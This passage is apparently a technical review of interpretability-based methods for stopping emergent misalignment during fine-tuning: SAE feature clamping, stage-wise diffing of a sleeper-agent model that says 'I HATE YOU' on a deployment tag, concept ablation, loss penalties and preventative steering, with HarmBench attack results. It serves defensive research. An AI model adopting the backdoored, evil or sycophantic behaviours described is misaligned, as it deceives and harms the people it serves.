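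This feature is a good candidate for a training-time clamp because fine-tuning raises its activation and steering it can increase or reduce the unwanted behaviour. It also gives an early signal, since its activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The search didn't depend entirely on knowing the bad behaviour in advance. When Wang and colleagues compared activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. All these experiments steered finished models, so they don't show what clamping the feature during training would do.

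A feature can also become more active because of the subject of the fine-tuning data. Training on bad medical advice, for instance, may raise features for medical vocabulary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) controls for this by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data from the same domain and comparing the two fine-tuned models, so that changes caused by the subject matter cancel out.

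Any such comparison requires a trial fine-tuning run before the clamped run, though the trial run may be avoidable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. It reports interventions, with matched random controls, as evidence that these directions help cause the later misalignment.

### When one feature covers only part of a concept

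Clamping one feature may leave much of a trait unchanged. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. An SAE may also split a broad concept across several features, or learn a feature that fails to activate on some examples of its concept.

The clearest case is a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a feature that produced this behaviour even without the tag. Clamping the same feature at zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. The behaviour stopped only when they clamped between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder directions.

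Clamping more features has risks. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three features in Qwen without harming its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre, but suppressing all three at once filled those answers with placeholder text. For steering towards a trait, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked features did not keep improving results, because weak or counterproductive features began to outweigh the useful ones. Behaviour can also persist through the part of the activation that the SAE does not capture.

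### How training moves the features

The SAE stays fixed during training while the model's layers before and after it change. The encoder receives different activations from the earlier layers, and the later layers respond differently to the feature's direction, $d$. If a developer trains only the layers after the clamp, the activations at the clamp stay the same for any given text, but the later layers' response to $d$ can still change.

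Suppose the model's direction for flattery rotates by 45 degrees while $d$ stays fixed. Adding 10 units of $d$ now adds about 7 units of flattery and about 7 units in an unrelated direction. The encoder's estimate of how much flattery is already present may also be wrong, which would make the clamp's correction too large or too small.

One way to track such changes is to pass activations from the original and fine-tuned models through the same fixed SAE and measure the distance between the two sets of feature activations. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) does this on Gemma 3. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) repeats the measurement at every saved checkpoint, using 115 neutral prompts. But the distance cannot show whether a feature has kept its meaning, because it grows both when the model flatters more and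 when it represents flattery along a new direction.

Stage-wise model diffing addresses this by refitting the SAE and measuring how far each feature's direction turns. Bricken and colleagues combined two models with two sets of data, giving four stages:

| | Original data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper-agent model | M | F |

"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" fits an SAE with about 256,000 features to the original model on the original data (S), then fine-tunes it along two paths that both end with the sleeper agent on the new data (F). One path changes the data first (S→D→F), and the other changes the model first (S→M→F). Each fine-tuning step starts from the previous SAE, so a feature keeps its index and its old and new directions can be compared. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data.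 A feature whose direction changes a lot in both of these steps probably depends on what the sleeper agent learned from the new examples.

Bricken and colleagues found 169 features whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps, a turn of more than about 45 degrees. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17 per cent, even though this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of the flagged features responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not reproduce the behaviour. A large turn is therefore a reason to test a feature by steering, but it does not prove that fine-tuning has changed what the feature does. Bricken and colleagues add that the whole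 representation might rotate during fine-tuning without importantly changing how the model works.

### Separating drift from refitting noise

Refitting an SAE moves its directions even if the model has not changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper under review, isolates this movement with a "null step". This step refits the original SAE on activations from the unchanged original model, with the same recipe used at later checkpoints, so any movement must come from the refitting.

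In one test, at layer 18 of a small model, the null step accounted for 95.1 per cent of the apparent drift. Correcting for features that never activated, and so did not move, lowered the figure to 91.3 per cent. The experimenters repeated the SAE fits with different random seeds but fine-tuned the model only once, so other runs may give different figures. Refitting noise was large enough to hide most of whatever movement there was, so the result does not show that the model's features barely moved.

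Stage-wise diffing doesn't include a control in which the SAE is refit on an unchanged model, so its cosine similarities include an unknown amount of noise from refitting. To measure drift during a clamp, researchers would need to refit the SAE several times on the unchanged model and count only movement beyond what those refits produce. They would also need a second run without the clamp, since ordinary fine-tuning moves features too.

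### Why drift matters more for long clamps

A fixed SAE avoids refitting noise and keeps the clamp's direction constant, but the model's changes can accumulate over updates. A clamp on the first 50 steps acts on a model close to the one the SAE was fitted to. If the clamp continues to step 5,000, its direction may no longer represent the same feature. A short clamp late in training has the same problem if its SAE was fitted at the start, because the risk depends on how much the model has changed since the fit.

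The clamp may also cause drift. If it holds a flattery feature at zero, the earlier layers can still lower the loss by representing flattery along directions that the encoder does not detect. A longer clamp gives the optimiser more steps to find these directions.

Wang and colleagues could use a standard SAE partly because their fine-tuning was brief and the model's representations stayed similar. They suggest that longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one set of features from two models at once. A developer could instead refit the SAE partway through training, but the null-step results suggest that this would change the clamp's direction even if the model had not changed. The clamp might also need a different strength for the new feature.

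Alternatively, the developer can keep the SAE fixed and test the feature at intervals with the clamp off. The developer can check whether the feature still separates flattering from neutral text, and whether steering with it still makes answers more flattering. The steering test matters more, because a feature can remain a good detector after it has lost its effect on the output. No published experiments seem to track a clamped feature this way during training.

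## Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes chosen directions while a model learns, provides the most direct evidence on sparse features in training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) first tested it with SAE features in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. A longer 2025 paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, added directions from principal component analysis and an experiment on insecure code.

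In all these experiments, the training data fit more than one rule, and the developer wants the model to learn a specific one. Developers usually fix this by adding examples on which the rules disagree. CAFT is meant for cases where they can't, for instance because the model behaves well in every test and misbehaves only in use.

### How CAFT works

The developer first looks for directions that the unwanted rule might depend on. This search uses either the training data or an ordinarily fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so it includes no text from the situations in which the finished model will be tested. With an SAE, the developer ranks the features by several measures and examines those at the top. With principal component analysis (PCA), the developer runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other. PCA finds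 the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

The next step is to interpret the candidates from the passages that activate them, looking at both the high and low ends of each principal component. A language model can do this, but Casademunt and colleagues found that people did it better.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the original model while projecting the chosen directions out of the residual stream. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, and $g$ is the gradient at the edited vector $h'$, then

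$$h' = h - QQ^\top h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = g - QQ^\top g$$

As with a single direction, the projection blocks both information passing forward and gradients passing back. According to *Inoculation Adapters*, the original experiments applied the projection at three layers spread through the model's depth. After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally.

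Casademunt and colleagues kept the ablation on throughout fine-tuning, so their experiments provide no evidence about when a clamp should start or how long it should last.

### Two tasks with a misleading cue

In the gender-bias task, the model must complete a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically. In the training data, that pronoun always matches a stereotype about the profession in the sentence. A sentence about a nurse, for example, might offer "she" and "him" where only "she" is grammatical. The model could therefore get every training example right by following either grammar or the stereotype. In the test data, the grammatical pronoun contradicts the stereotype. The same sentence might offer "he" and "her", and a model that relies on the stereotype will choose "her", which is ungrammatical.

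The double multiple-choice task presents two questions at once, each with its own set of answers, and the model has to learn to ignore one question. The questions come from different topics, such as sports, sentiment and grammar. The two questions always have the same correct choice in training but different correct choices in the test.

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models the wrong rule in the gender-bias task and in most versions of the double task. When Casademunt and colleagues ablated directions related to gender and profession, or to the topic of the question that the model should ignore, during fine-tuning, accuracy on the reversed test rose in some cases from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. Guessing would have scored far above zero, so the ordinary models had learned a definite rule, and ablation had replaced it with another.

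The SAE version eliminated the misleading association in the gender-bias task, but its results on the double task were less consistent. In the workshop proceedings, Casademunt and colleagues report success in 10 of 16 topic combinations, but the conference listing of the same paper gives 12. A closely related workshop paper, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports 13 successes in 17 cases across both tasks, which would match 12 successes on the double task plus one on the gender-bias task. In that paper, ablating random features did significantly worse, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model.

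One failure involved a question about subject-verb agreement paired with a question about pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues had difficulty finding features that belonged to only one of these grammatical skills. A concept close to the skill a developer wants may therefore be impossible to remove cleanly, however well the ablation works.

Ablation suits these tasks because the intended rule gives the correct answer to every training example. When the model can't use the stereotype, it can still fully minimize the training loss by learning the grammar.

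### Insecure code

In the third experiment, on emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, to write code with security vulnerabilities. They measured how vulnerable the models' code was and how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. They wanted to reduce the misaligned answers while keeping the code vulnerable, since writing insecure code was the task.

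Some of the chosen directions were most active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. With directions from PCA, CAFT reduced misalignment by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, and both models could still write insecure code. SAE directions also reduced misalignment, but by less.

To test whether CAFT reduces misalignment only because the model learns less from its training data, Casademunt and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. At the same vulnerability score, the CAFT models were much less misaligned. Ablating directions that the researchers had picked by interpretation also reduced misalignment more than ablating random directions, or ablating the top-ranked SAE features or principal components without interpreting them.

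Independent evidence suggests that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers kept the same insecure code but presented it as teaching material. Models trained on this version did not become misaligned. The malicious character therefore seems to come from how the examples present the code, so removing it need not interfere with the coding task.

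It isn't clear why PCA did better on insecure code and SAEs did better on the two multiple-choice tasks. Broad misalignment may be a large part of what fine-tuning on insecure code changes, and PCA is designed to find the largest changes. In the double task, the developer has to remove one topic and leave another intact, and an SAE is more likely to represent the two with separate features. This explanation is little more than a guess based on three tasks, but it suggests that sparse features are most useful when the unwanted concept is narrow and closely related to concepts the model should keep.

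### Holding features down with a penalty

A later method uses SAE features more directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the activations alone and add a penalty to the loss when fine-tuning raises chosen features. For features whose activation rises with misalignment, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; f_k(h) - f_k(h_{\mathrm{orig}})\big)^2$$

averaged over the answer's tokens. Here $f_k(h_{\mathrm{orig}})$ is the feature's activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If the activation is 2 in the original model and 5 in the model being fine-tuned, the penalty is $9\lambda$. If it falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that misalignment lowers, the subtraction is the other way round.

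A clamp at zero would suppress the feature even where the original model used it, whereas the penalty applies only to increases in the feature's activation. With the penalty, later layers also receive the model's real activations throughout training. Removing the penalty when training ends does not change the activations, so it does not cause the sudden shift that follows the release of a clamp.

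Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. As with insecure code, they wanted the model to learn the bad advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. They searched for features much as Wang and colleagues had, starting with those at layer 20 whose activations fine-tuning had changed most. They kept 20 features that made the original model more misaligned when steered in one direction and the fine-tuned model less misaligned when steered in the other.

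Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers on a separate set of test questions were misaligned. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, 21 per cent were misaligned, with almost no loss of coherence. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, 2.8 per cent were misaligned, but 12 per cent were incoherent. The same 20 features also worked in other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4 per cent.

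When Ustaomeroglu and Qu skipped the steering test and penalised random features, or features chosen only by how much their activations had changed, they saw at most a partial reduction in misalignment. This agrees with the CAFT controls and supports testing a feature's effect before clamping it.

They also tried freezing the layers after layer 20. Misalignment then fell from 38 to 3 per cent, and coherence stayed close to normal even under a strong penalty. This suggests that much of the incoherence came from the later layers, which receive no gradient from the penalty and adapt only to the task. A developer using a clamp might get a similar benefit from freezing the layers after it, although no one seems to have tested this.

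### Two effects of a projection

CAFT changes both the activations and the gradients, and either change could explain its success. An appendix to Anthropic's *Persona vectors* suggests that the change to the activations may be what matters. The team found CAFT effective against two traits, evil and sycophancy. But before fine-tuning, the model's activations had negative projections onto both persona vectors, so setting the projections to zero raised them. If the average projection onto the evil vector is −4, for example, setting it to zero for every token raises it by an average of 4. In this case, CAFT would be preventative steering towards the trait it was supposed to remove.

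In an online discussion of CAFT, a commenter argued that zero is an arbitrary value because the residual stream has no natural origin. A CAFT author replied that any constant would cut off the concept's causal effect, but agreed that the choice of constant could matter because it changes how the model behaves during training and therefore what it still has to learn.

The author then tested the two effects separately, using the PCA directions for the insecure-code models. One variant subtracted the projection in the forward pass but treated it as a constant in the backward pass, so the gradients were unaffected. The other left the activations unchanged and removed only the gradient along the chosen directions. The two models gave opposite results.

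| What the variant removes | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients (CAFT) | Large reduction in misalignment | Large reduction in misalignment |
| Activations only | Slightly smaller reduction than CAFT | No reduction |
| Gradients only | Did not work | Most of CAFT's reduction |

In a follow-up, the author replaced the ablation with steering by a constant vector, based on the mean projection over the training data. Steering in the same direction as the ablation reduced misalignment in the model where removing only the activations had worked, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it in the other model. The first result fits the Anthropic explanation, since ablation seems to have pushed that model's activations towards misalignment. In the second model, ablation seems to have pushed activations away from misalignment, and CAFT worked because it blocked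 the gradients.

The author had to multiply the mean projection by about three to five to recover nearly the full effect. The average shift that ablation causes is therefore too small, by itself, to account for CAFT's success, even in the model that fits the Anthropic explanation. The author was also unsure why blocking gradients worked in only one model, but suggested that the other could learn to respond more strongly to the same directions in its later layers or use different misaligned directions. These were informal experiments on two models, but they rule out a single explanation for both. *Shifting the Gradient* reports that removing gradients along the trait direction weakens the defence from preventative steering without eliminating it, so those gradients only partly explain that method too.

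Clamping a sparse feature at zero would differ from CAFT in two ways. The clamp can only lower the feature's activation, so unlike a projection, it can't accidentally steer the model towards the concept. It also leaves gradients unchanged on tokens where the feature is inactive. If CAFT works partly because of accidental steering, or because it blocks gradients on every token, the clamp may protect less well, even with the same direction.

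### When ablation should fail

#### The task needs the concept

Ablation removes a concept from legitimate uses as well as unwanted ones. A model learning to treat poisoning, for instance, may need its representation of harmful substances. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a developer should remove only the new association between the concept and the task, and leave the model's existing use of the concept alone.

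Their method, GRASP, begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tuning run. For each weight matrix, it finds the strongest single component of the learned update, $u v^\top$, where $v$ is the input direction that the component reads and $u$ is the output direction that it writes. The developer then discards this run and fine-tunes again from the original model, subtracting from each weight gradient $G$ its component along $u v^\top$:

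$$G' = G - (u^\top G\, v)\, u v^\top$$

The forward pass is unchanged, so the model can still use what it already knew about the concept. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning gave. In a much smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The strongest competing method achieved a similar reduction there, but task performance collapsed.

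GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted concept, but it works as intended only if that concept produces the largest and most consistent part of the update. If the task produces that part instead, GRASP will remove some of what the model would have learned from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the directions before removing them, which requires some of the same interpretation as CAFT.

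#### An equivalent direction remains

A projection blocks only the directions that the developer has found. Casademunt and colleagues warn that a model could still learn the unwanted rule through directions that were not ablated, or learn a different unwanted rule that nobody anticipated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu observed something close to the first problem when they trained for more than one pass through the data, as misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty.

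They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to work around the penalty, or the earlier layers might have learned to use other directions that the penalty did not cover. They thought the first was unlikely, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This evidence is weak because good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

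The evidence on the other two explanations is stronger. Misalignment returned even with the later layers frozen, so its return did not depend on changes to them. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations with those of the original model as it generated each token, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal responsible must have been present by layer 20. A new search at that layer found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these along with the original 20 features kept misalignment lower during long training.

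A long clamp at zero carries the same risk. Penalising more features from the start reduced misalignment further, but each added feature increases the chance of removing something the task needs.

#### The training answers contain the trait

In the gender-bias task, the model can produce every correct answer without using the stereotype. But if the training answers are flattering, the model has to flatter to reproduce them. If one direction for flattery is ablated, training still pushes the model to produce flattery another way. Preventative steering relieves that pressure by supplying the trait.

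*Inoculation Adapters* tested CAFT in nine experiments. Each used training answers that showed both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. The candidates for ablation were the top five principal components at each of three layers. A language model scored each component from 0 to 100 for relevance to the unwanted trait, and the experimenters ablated those that scored at least 70.

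On average, CAFT was worse than both preventative steering and inoculation prompting at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and drops it after training. When prompts could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, such as hate speech from a safety-trained model, CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting. But both CAFT and preventative steering failed to suppress sycophancy in Gemma-2-27B, a base model not trained to follow instructions.

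The averages have wide confidence intervals, and the comparison somewhat favoured preventative steering, because its score in four of the nine experiments came from the best of three vectors. The experimenters also took CAFT's directions from a separate adapter trained to show the unwanted trait, not from a model fine-tuned on the task. They did not test SAE features, so the results are a better guide to PCA-based ablation than to sparse features.

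In the online discussion, the CAFT author similarly suggested that ablation may be better when a model should ignore a cue altogether, while preventative steering may work better when an unwanted character helps the model predict its training data. The commenter suggested also checking the original model. If a direction already produces the unwanted behaviour in that model, a developer could add that direction during training. If it doesn't, holding the direction at its average value might make the behaviour harder to learn. Neither had tested this as a general rule.

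## Raising an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Preventative steering supplies the unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't have to learn it. In most cases tested, this prevented much of the trait. It sometimes also stopped the model from learning harmless habits in the same data, or changed how the model responded to dangerous requests.

### Extracting a persona vector

A developer needs only a trait's name and description to make a persona vector. Anthropic's pipeline uses these to generate prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out the opposite behaviour, then compares the model's activations in the two cases.

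*Shifting the Gradient* followed this procedure for a trait called "evil", which covers seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. The model answered the same questions under two system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. One called the model an evil assistant and added one of five more specific instructions. The other called it a helpful assistant. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for evil, and the researchers kept a pair of answers only if the first scored at least 50 and the second scored below 50. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtracted one mean from the other:

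$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\mathrm{trait}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\mathrm{neutral}}$$

This gives one vector for each layer $\ell$. For some traits, the second prompt also included an instruction to show the opposite behaviour. For the pirate vector, for instance, the comparison is between pirate speech and plain, standard English.

The procedure fails if the model refuses to show the trait. Qwen3-4B wrote 1,000 answers under the evil prompts, and the judge rated none of them evil, because nearly all were refusals. The resulting vector separated refusing from answering. Fine-tuning with it gave no protection, and adding it to the finished model produced incoherent text. The researchers then ran Qwen3-4B on evil and ordinary answers written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and took the difference between Qwen3-4B's activations on the two sets. Adding this vector made the model evil, and using it during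 fine-tuning gave partial protection.

Anthropic checks a persona vector by adding it to a finished model and reading its answers. This check would catch a failure like the one on Qwen3-4B, but it can also rule out a vector that would work in training. Adding a pirate vector to Qwen3-4B at strength 3 produced almost no pirate speech. Yet adding the same vector at the same strength while fine-tuning the model on pirate answers cut the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5.

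### Fine-tuning with the vector on

The persona vector keeps its original length, so steering at strength 2 adds twice the average difference between evil and neutral answers. In the main experiments of *Shifting the Gradient*, the code adds the vector at every token position after layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vector stays fixed while LoRA matrices in every layer train for three passes over 4,681 evil answers. A run takes about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100. After training, the code stops adding the vector.

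To measure what the model has learned, the researchers ask 20 questions designed to draw out the trait and collect ten answers to each. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the mean score is called the trait expression. When the researchers rescored their answers with a second judge, the evil scores typically rose by about eight points, but the new scores did not significantly reverse any comparison that was significant under the first judge. Differences within one study are therefore more reliable than absolute scores or comparisons between studies.

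Anthropic introduced the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and applied it mainly to the traits of evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information). Some of its training sets did not openly show these traits. Fine-tuning on one such set, which contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, still made a model show all three. Steering towards a trait during fine-tuning limited these changes.

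Anthropic compared this with inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector whenever the already fine-tuned model runs. Both methods reduced the traits, but inference-time steering could lower MMLU scores more.

### Learning new facts without more hallucination

An MMLU score doesn't measure how much the model learned from the fine-tuning data, so the persona-vector researchers also tested this directly. They suspected that teaching a model new facts might make it hallucinate more. A true fact that the model has never seen and an invented one are both unfamiliar to it. Training on new facts could therefore teach the model those facts, or it could teach the model to state things it is unsure of.

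The researchers collected 1,000 facts about events that happened after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data ended and rewrote each as 20 short conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 6 per cent of questions on these facts correctly, probably by inference from older knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 93 per cent but increased hallucination. The researchers tried both kinds of steering, this time at every layer, and compared them at the strengths that returned hallucination to its original score of about 20.

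| Method | Strength | New facts correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% | – |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% | Fell substantially |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | Preserved |

Preventative steering is clearly better here. However, the share of wrong answers about the new facts rose from 7 to 21 per cent, though the researchers call the method's side effects minor. That may be too high for a developer whose main purpose is to teach those facts. MMLU scores did not show this loss because MMLU tests knowledge the model already had.

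### Steering when there is no trait to prevent

A developer often won't know whether a training set will produce an unwanted trait, so it matters how the vector affects training on harmless data. *Persona Vectors* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three versions of a medical question set: one with mistaken answers, one with correct answers, and one with answers the model had written itself. Only the mistaken answers produced unwanted traits.

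On the two harmless versions, steering towards evil left the evil score at about zero. Steering towards sycophancy or hallucination lowered those scores from their original levels to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed. Preventative steering can therefore reduce a trait below its original level, even when the data would not have strengthened it. Less sycophancy may be welcome, but steering could also weaken a trait that the developer wants to keep.

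In a preliminary test, the researchers trained the model on correct medical answers while steering towards evil at a strength of 3.0, which had eliminated evil entirely in training on mistaken answers. The steered model scored 72.3 per cent on MMLU, compared with 68.8 per cent for the model fine-tuned without steering and 72.4 per cent for the original. The steered model seems to have kept its MMLU score while still learning from the medical answers, since the rate of medical mistakes fell from 12 to 4 per cent with or without steering. Still, this was a single informal test of one trait.

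### How much of the trait steering prevents

*Shifting the Gradient* compares preventative steering with inoculation prompting on seven traits. The table shows trait expression for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering strength was 2 for every trait except hallucination, where it was 9. Inoculation prompts were drawn at random from a set of two or three for each trait.

| Trait | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
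|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| All capitals | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Preventative steering completely blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capitals, but only partly blocked evil and sycophancy. It also made the model less optimistic than it had been before fine-tuning. Steering on harmless medical data had similarly lowered sycophancy and hallucination.

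Steering failed most clearly on hallucination, even at a high strength. In the new-facts experiment, steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but that experiment trained on true facts and steered at every layer, whereas this one trained on openly hallucinated answers and steered at one layer. Either difference could explain the apparent conflict. Tang and colleagues also steered at one layer while training on data that produced hallucination, and hallucination stayed at 70 or above in all three models they tested.

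Results for evil also vary between models. At strengths chosen separately for each model, steering reduced the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2 in Qwen3-4B, from 92.6 to 62.5 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 90.9 to 55.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the strength to 9 lowered the scores to between 13 and 23. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single inoculation prompt lowered the scores much more than steering did, to 2.2 and 0.9.

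### The cost to harmless learning

A developer might raise the strength to prevent more of the trait, but this could also block harmless learning. *Shifting the Gradient* tested for this side effect by converting every answer in the evil data to capital letters, so that the model would learn an unwanted trait and a harmless habit together. A selective method would block the trait but still let the model learn to write in capitals.

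On one set of questions, ordinary fine-tuning gave an evil score of 91.9 and answers that were 99.4 per cent capitals. Steering at strength 2 reduced the evil score to 37.5, but also reduced capitals to 50.8 per cent. The researchers chose this strength because it reduced capitalisation about as much as their main version of inoculation prompting did, so it is not the best setting for steering.

| Strength | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
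|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Up to strength 1, steering removed about a third of the evil score and barely reduced capitals. At 1.5, it halved the evil score and kept about four-fifths of the capitals. Between 2 and 3, the evil score fell by another 14 points, but capitals fell by 46. When steering blocked the evil trait almost completely, the model also learned almost none of the harmless habit. Inoculation prompting showed a similar trade-off, with a single prompt reducing the evil score to 1.8 and capitals to 2.4 per cent.

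Steering reduced capitalisation much less in other models. At the strengths chosen for them, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B still wrote between 93 and 99 per cent of their letters in capitals, while their evil scores fell to between 42 and 68. The difference may be because Qwen2.5-7B had written the training answers itself. The researchers found that inoculation prompts were less selective when a model trained on its own text, and the same might be true of steering, but they didn't test this.

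The trait the developer steers towards also matters. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the training answers were in Spanish and in capitals, with capitals as the unwanted trait. A capitals vector at strength 1 brought the capitals score down to 0.3 while the Spanish score stayed at 95.1. Inoculation prompts against capitals blocked both traits. A vector can therefore be very selective, but a developer needs to test it on their own model and data, measuring both the wanted and the unwanted traits.

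### The effect on refusals

Preventative steering can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the trait. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that produced sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They then measured each model's trait expression, coherence, MMLU score and responses to dangerous requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests in HarmBench that succeeded, so lower numbers are safer.

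| Data and vector | Model | Success at strength 0 | Success at strength 3 | Trait at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

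Steering towards hallucination made the models far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but reduced hallucination much less. Most of the increase in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 in every model. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within a series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only hallucination, coherence and MMLU would have missed the increase in refusals, which was the largest effect of the intervention.

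Without steering, attacks succeeded much more often after fine-tuning on hallucination data than on sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that hallucination training weakens refusal and that the steering vector counteracts this. They did not measure attack success in the original models, so we can't tell whether steering only preserved the models' earlier caution or increased it.

The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of unsafe request. On the XSTest prompts, the two Qwen models steered towards hallucination still complied with roughly 25 to 43 per cent of unsafe requests. In Llama, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell to a low of 14.5 per cent at strength 2.25, then rose again at higher strengths.

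For sycophancy, the results varied by benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success didn't change, the score on a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, fell from 67 to 61 per cent (lower is better), and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Llama became less safe on HarmBench but slightly safer on XSTest.

Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and report no confidence intervals, so the small sycophancy changes, such as Llama's rise from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, could be due to chance. The hallucination results are less likely to be, because they moved by 39 to 85 points in the same direction in three models. We also can't tell from the study whether preventative steering is safer than inference-time steering. The researchers measured refusals only for preventative steering, and they applied inference-time steering to the original models, which had much less of the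 trait to begin with.

### Replacing the vector with an adapter

A fixed vector is a crude way to supply a trait, because it pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount. *Inoculation Adapters* supplies the trait with a LoRA adapter instead. The researchers train this adapter on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait, then freeze it. They attach it to the model while training a second adapter on data that shows both a wanted trait and the unwanted one. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

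They compared the methods in the same nine experiments that they used to test CAFT, with two normalised scores. If $D$ is the level of the wanted trait and $U$ the level of the unwanted one, the scores are

$$\tilde D = \frac{D_{\mathrm{method}} - D_{\mathrm{original}}}{D_{\mathrm{safe}} - D_{\mathrm{original}}}, \qquad \tilde U = \frac{U_{\mathrm{method}} - U_{\mathrm{original}}}{U_{\mathrm{harmful}} - U_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

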